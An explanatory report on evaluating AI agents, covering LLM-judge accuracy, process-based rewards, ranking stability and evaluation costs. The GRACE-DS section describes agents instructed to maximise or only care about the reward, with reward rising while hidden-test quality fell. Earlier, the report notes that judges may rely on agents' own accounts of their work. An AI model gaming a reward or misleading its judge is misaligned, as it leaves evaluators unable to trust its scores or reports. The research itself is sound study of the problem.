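Many process rules can only be checked by a judge that can read. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested how well language models judge web agents. Four agents, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, attempted tasks such as finding a phone in online classified ads and making an offer in a comment. Six experts labelled the 1,302 trajectories, recording whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary steps that could have side effects, and whether it had gone in circles. On the trajectories that a second expert also labelled, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

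In the table, a grader's precision is the share of its accepted runs that the experts also accepted. Its recall is the share of the experts' accepted runs that the grader also accepted.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

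Experts agreed with 69.8% of GPT-4o's decisions to accept a run as successful, and none of the 12 judges did better. The rule-based graders accepted fewer failed runs but rejected 44% of the successful ones.

The judges' precision was low partly because the agents succeeded only 28% of the time. Huang reanalysed the same data and found that GPT-4o-mini accepted 18% of the failed runs, which implies that it accepted about 82% of the successful ones. At those rates, its precision would be about 64% when agents succeed 28% of the time and 95% when they succeed 80% of the time. Newer judges may also be more accurate than these models from 2024 and early 2025.

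Some evidence suggests that the judge relied on the agent's own account of its work. Lù and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini with and without two views of the final web page, a screenshot and a text outline. Without either, the judge had little evidence besides the agent's record of its steps, yet its precision was 60.7%, compared with 61.5% to 64.5% with one or both. The final page is often the best evidence of whether the agent did what it claimed, so including it should have raised precision more. To find out how easily a false claim misleads a judge, researchers would have to alter the agent's account and leave its actions unchanged.

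GPT-4o-mini was much worse at finding side effects. With the text outline, it caught 71% of the cases that the experts had found, but only 7% of its warnings were correct. Those rates imply roughly 700 warnings for about 70 real cases. An evaluator who disqualified every run with a warning would wrongly exclude most of the runs. The judge was better at detecting repetition. There, 79% of its warnings were correct, but it missed more than half of the cases.

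Huang also compared the rankings and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first by the experts' labels, with a success rate of 33.9% to GPT-4o's 32.8%, while GPT-4o comes first by GPT-4o-mini's labels. The rule-based graders also reverse the order of one of the six pairs of agents.

However, the experts' labels do not firmly establish that Claude is better. The gap is about four tasks, and with three of the benchmarks weighted equally, the two agents' 95% intervals mostly overlap (25% to 36% for Claude and 22% to 34% for GPT-4o). To reverse this gap, GPT-4o-mini needed to accept only about one percentage point more of GPT-4o's failures than of Claude's, by the grader-error formula. OpenAI made both the judge and the agent it ranked higher, but the reversal could have happened without favouritism.

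An evaluator with some expert labels can partly correct a judge. Huang fitted a statistical model that predicts the experts' verdict from the judge's verdict and the benchmark, then tested it on each of four agents in turn, leaving that agent out of the fitting. For all four, the predictions were closer to the experts' labels than the judge's raw verdicts were. This works for overall success rates, but it would take many more labels to tell two similar agents apart. To measure the difference between their false positive rates to within one point, when both are near 18%, an evaluator would need expert labels for about 11,000 failed runs from each agent, while *AgentRewardBench* has about 235.

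### Aiming for the process score

Mistakes in a score matter more once agents have a reason to exploit them. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data-science tasks. The agent receives a table, such as a bank's customer records, and has to build a model that predicts one column, such as which customers will leave. It has at most eight actions to plan, inspect the data, write code and revise its model. The test system hides the answers for two sets of rows. The agent can get its score on the first set, the validation data, while it works. The system scores the model on the second set, the hidden test, only once at the end.

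Programs also check the agent's work for good practice. Before deductions, the reward is

w = 0.55 · performance + 0.15 · plan + 0.30 · code

Performance measures how good the predictions are, on a scale where 0 matches a trivial model and 1 matches a reference model. The plan score depends on how much of a checklist the agent's plan covers, and the code score is the average of checks such as whether the model handles missing values properly. Penalties can remove up to 60% of w. A critical error, such as leakage, sets the reward for that step to zero. Leakage means the agent uses information about the answers that it would not have in practice.

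Eight language models attempted ten tasks six times each, for a total of 480 runs per version of the instructions. Two versions told the agent to maximise the reward, and one of these also named the public criteria. In a smaller test, the instructions told the agent to care only about the reward and deliberately not solve the task.

| Instructions | Runs | Reward | Quality on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
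| Ordinary | 480 | 0.600 | 0.754 |
| Maximise the reward | 480 | 0.602 | 0.704 |
| Maximise the reward, criteria named | 480 | 0.614 | 0.715 |
| Ordinary, runs matched to the smaller test | 120 | 0.630 | 0.747 |
| Care only about the reward, do not solve the task | 120 | 0.603 | 0.664 |

Telling the agent to maximise the reward raised the reward by at most 0.014 and lowered the final model's quality by 0.04 to 0.05. Of the first three agents, the ordinary one ranks last by reward but first by the hidden test. The differences in reward are tiny, but the 95% intervals for both drops in quality exclude zero.

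This is what Goodhart's law predicts for a process score, although the pressure in the experiment was light. The agents had only an instruction and couldn't see the exact checks. Training a model on this reward, or using it to choose among many scaffolds, would apply much more pressure. GRACE-DS shows that reward and quality can move in opposite directions, but not how far apart training would drive them.

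The smaller test is also weak evidence about deliberate cheating. None of its runs attempted a forbidden action, so it doesn't measure how well the system blocks such attempts, as Tsymbalov and colleagues note. The agents kept almost 90% of their usual quality, so they can't have very closely followed the instruction not to solve the task.

The formula limits gaming because performance has more than half of the weight. An agent with perfect plan and code scores but no predictive performance would score only 0.45. But in AgentLens's quality score, passing the tests is worth 10 points out of 100, so an agent could gain much more from looking orderly.

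The reward also misjudged the workflows when nobody was trying to game it:

| Workflow | Reward | Quality, completed runs | Quality, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.475 | 0.604 | 0.536 |
| Repeated fresh attempts | 0.531 | 0.716 | 0.686 |
| Free-form agent | 0.647 | 0.762 | 0.527 |
| Fixed order of stages | 0.605 | 0.779 | 0.655 |
| Flexible order of stages | 0.600 | 0.779 | 0.754 |

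The free-form agent had the highest reward and the lowest overall quality. It often built good models, but 31% of its runs did not end in a valid submission and so counted as zero. Tsymbalov and colleagues report that reward and quality rise together across workflows, but they measure quality only on completed runs. Across the seven main workflows, the rank correlation between reward and quality is about 0.7 for completed runs and about zero when quality is measured on all runs.

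Some of the individual checks were still useful. Two workflows that made repeated fresh attempts had respectable average quality, but 5% and 7% of their runs contained leakage errors. The flexible workflow had one critical error in 480 runs. A company that looked only at the final scores could have adopted a method that sometimes uses data it shouldn't.

### Stability under other formulas

Process scores have many weights, and a ranking that depended on the choice of weights would be hard to trust. *DMAIC-Bench* tests this with 13 models and 97 tasks from industrial quality control. In each task, the result of one analysis determines whether the next is valid. For example, inspectors on an electronics line accept or reject circuit boards by eye. If a study finds that their decisions still don't match the answer key after the company rewrites the criteria, the agent should stop, because the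 rejection records can't show how well the line is working.

The reward is

reward = H · (1 − misuse) · integrity

where H is the harmonic mean of four scores: how many of the required analyses the agent ran, how many of its analyses were required, how accurate its numbers were, and how often it chose correctly between continuing and stopping. Misuse is a penalty for violating statistical assumptions. Integrity is 0 if the agent used data that the system had withheld, and 1 otherwise.

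The developers recalculated the ranking with 11 other formulas. Some replaced the harmonic mean with an ordinary average or with the lowest of the four scores, and others removed a penalty or increased it. All 11 kept the same top three, no model moved more than two places, and the rank correlation with the original was at least 0.98. A ranking based only on the choice between continuing and stopping had a correlation of 0.90 with the original, and one model fell out of the top three.

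The weights therefore matter little here, but a stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing, because different averages of the same four scores tend to agree whatever those scores measure. The benchmark is meant to test whether agents stop when the evidence warrants it. All 13 models did so in only 10% to 25% of cases, while their rewards ranged from 0.379 to 0.662. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest rate of correct stops but came eighth by reward. It was also the model most likely to go wrong when it should have continued, so it may just have been more inclined to stop.

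Changing the instructions affected the models' rankings more than any of the formulas did. When the developers added a paragraph to tell the models that a justified stop counted as completing the task, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from ninth to third and DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from sixth to eleventh. The rank correlation between the new and original orders was about 0.78. Many of the models in the middle have similar rewards, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

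The developers also compared their reading of the logs with the judgment of certified quality-improvement experts, who read the agents' reports without knowing which agent wrote them. The experts covered 60 decisions by 11 models:

| Correct decision | Correct according to the log | Correct according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 17% | 50% |
| Continue | 90% | 75% |

The log-based score counts any forbidden analysis as an error, even if the agent later disregards the result. In the circuit-board example, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the inspection study had failed, then analysed the rejection records anyway and planned to label the results as unsuitable for certifying the line. Among 32 sampled cases in which the log showed an error at a point where the agent should have stopped, 17 reports relied on invalid evidence. The other 15 withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that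 the experts accepted.

Whether those 15 are failures depends on the job. A manager who reads only the report may not care about an unused calculation, but the same habit could be wasteful if each analysis used up material or machine time. The sample is too small to show whether the experts would rank the models differently. Three language models that read the same reports agreed only moderately with the experts, so they could not reliably replace them.

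### Predicting later performance

A buyer needs a score that predicts how an agent will do on work it hasn't seen yet. Tsymbalov and colleagues provide a limited test, because they can compare the rewards an agent collected during a run with its result on the hidden rows. They calculated rank correlations within each task and averaged them over the ten tasks:

| What the reward counts | Average correlation with final quality |
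|---|---|
| Performance on validation data only | 0.24 |
| Performance, plan and code, with the standard weights | 0.18 |
| Plan and code, equally weighted | 0.09 |
| Code checks only | 0.05 |

The outcome part of the reward predicted the final outcome best, but all four correlations are weak, and the 95% interval for code checks alone includes zero. The test somewhat favours outcome grading, because final quality is itself an outcome. A process score might better predict something else, such as how often an agent will break a rule. The test also used new rows from the same tables, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

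Whether pass^k is a better metric than the ordinary pass rate depends on whether the work repeats. In the earlier example, agent A had the higher pass rate (0.70 to 0.60), but agent B had the higher pass^4 (0.60 to 0.24). Pass^4 is the right comparison if a customer brings the same task four times. If the customer brings four different tasks chosen at random, B's chance of solving all four is 0.6⁴, or 0.13, while A's is still 0.24. The ordinary pass rate is then the better guide, because it alone determines how many failures to expect. B's consistency is useful only if tasks recur or if someone learns which tasks to give it.

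*DMAIC-Bench* reports results in which the ranking of two models depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra made every decision correctly in all three attempts on 28 of the 97 tasks, compared with 21 for GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 made every decision correctly in at least one attempt on 36 tasks, compared with 32 for Astra. Both counts come from the same three attempts at each task, so they can't show which measure would better predict the result of a fourth.

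Evidence from deployment is harder to collect. Tsymbalov and colleagues say their organisation has used an early version of GRACE-DS to screen language models, but they leave a detailed study of deployment to future work. Anthropic recommends A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of an agent, to measure actual results such as whether users complete their tasks. A developer could rank several versions by pass rate, pass^k and a gated score, then see which ranking best matches the results from users. Such a test would take days or weeks and a lot of traffic, and it could miss the violations the gate is meant to catch, because a customer who receives an improper refund has no reason to complain.

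### Runs and judging

The scores differ in what an evaluator has to pay for:

| Score | Runs | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | One per task | A program |
| pass^3 | At least three per task | A program |
| Gate with exact rules | One per task | A program, once someone has written the rules |
| Gate with a model as judge | One per task | Model calls for every run, plus expert labels to check the judge |
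| AgentLens's quality score | One per task, plus five passing runs for reference | A program |

Repeating runs is easy but multiplies the cost of an evaluation. In two transcripts published with *DMAIC-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra's runs cost $0.43 and $0.58. If these costs are typical, one attempt at all 97 tasks costs about $50, and three attempts cost about $150.

Reading a trajectory can be much cheaper than producing another one. AgentPex's model calls cost about two cents per run, though on different and probably shorter tasks. Finding out how often the judge is wrong costs more. For *AgentRewardBench*, six experts together gave 3,906 answers, three for each of 1,302 trajectories, and an evaluator who switches to a different kind of task or a new judge needs new labels.
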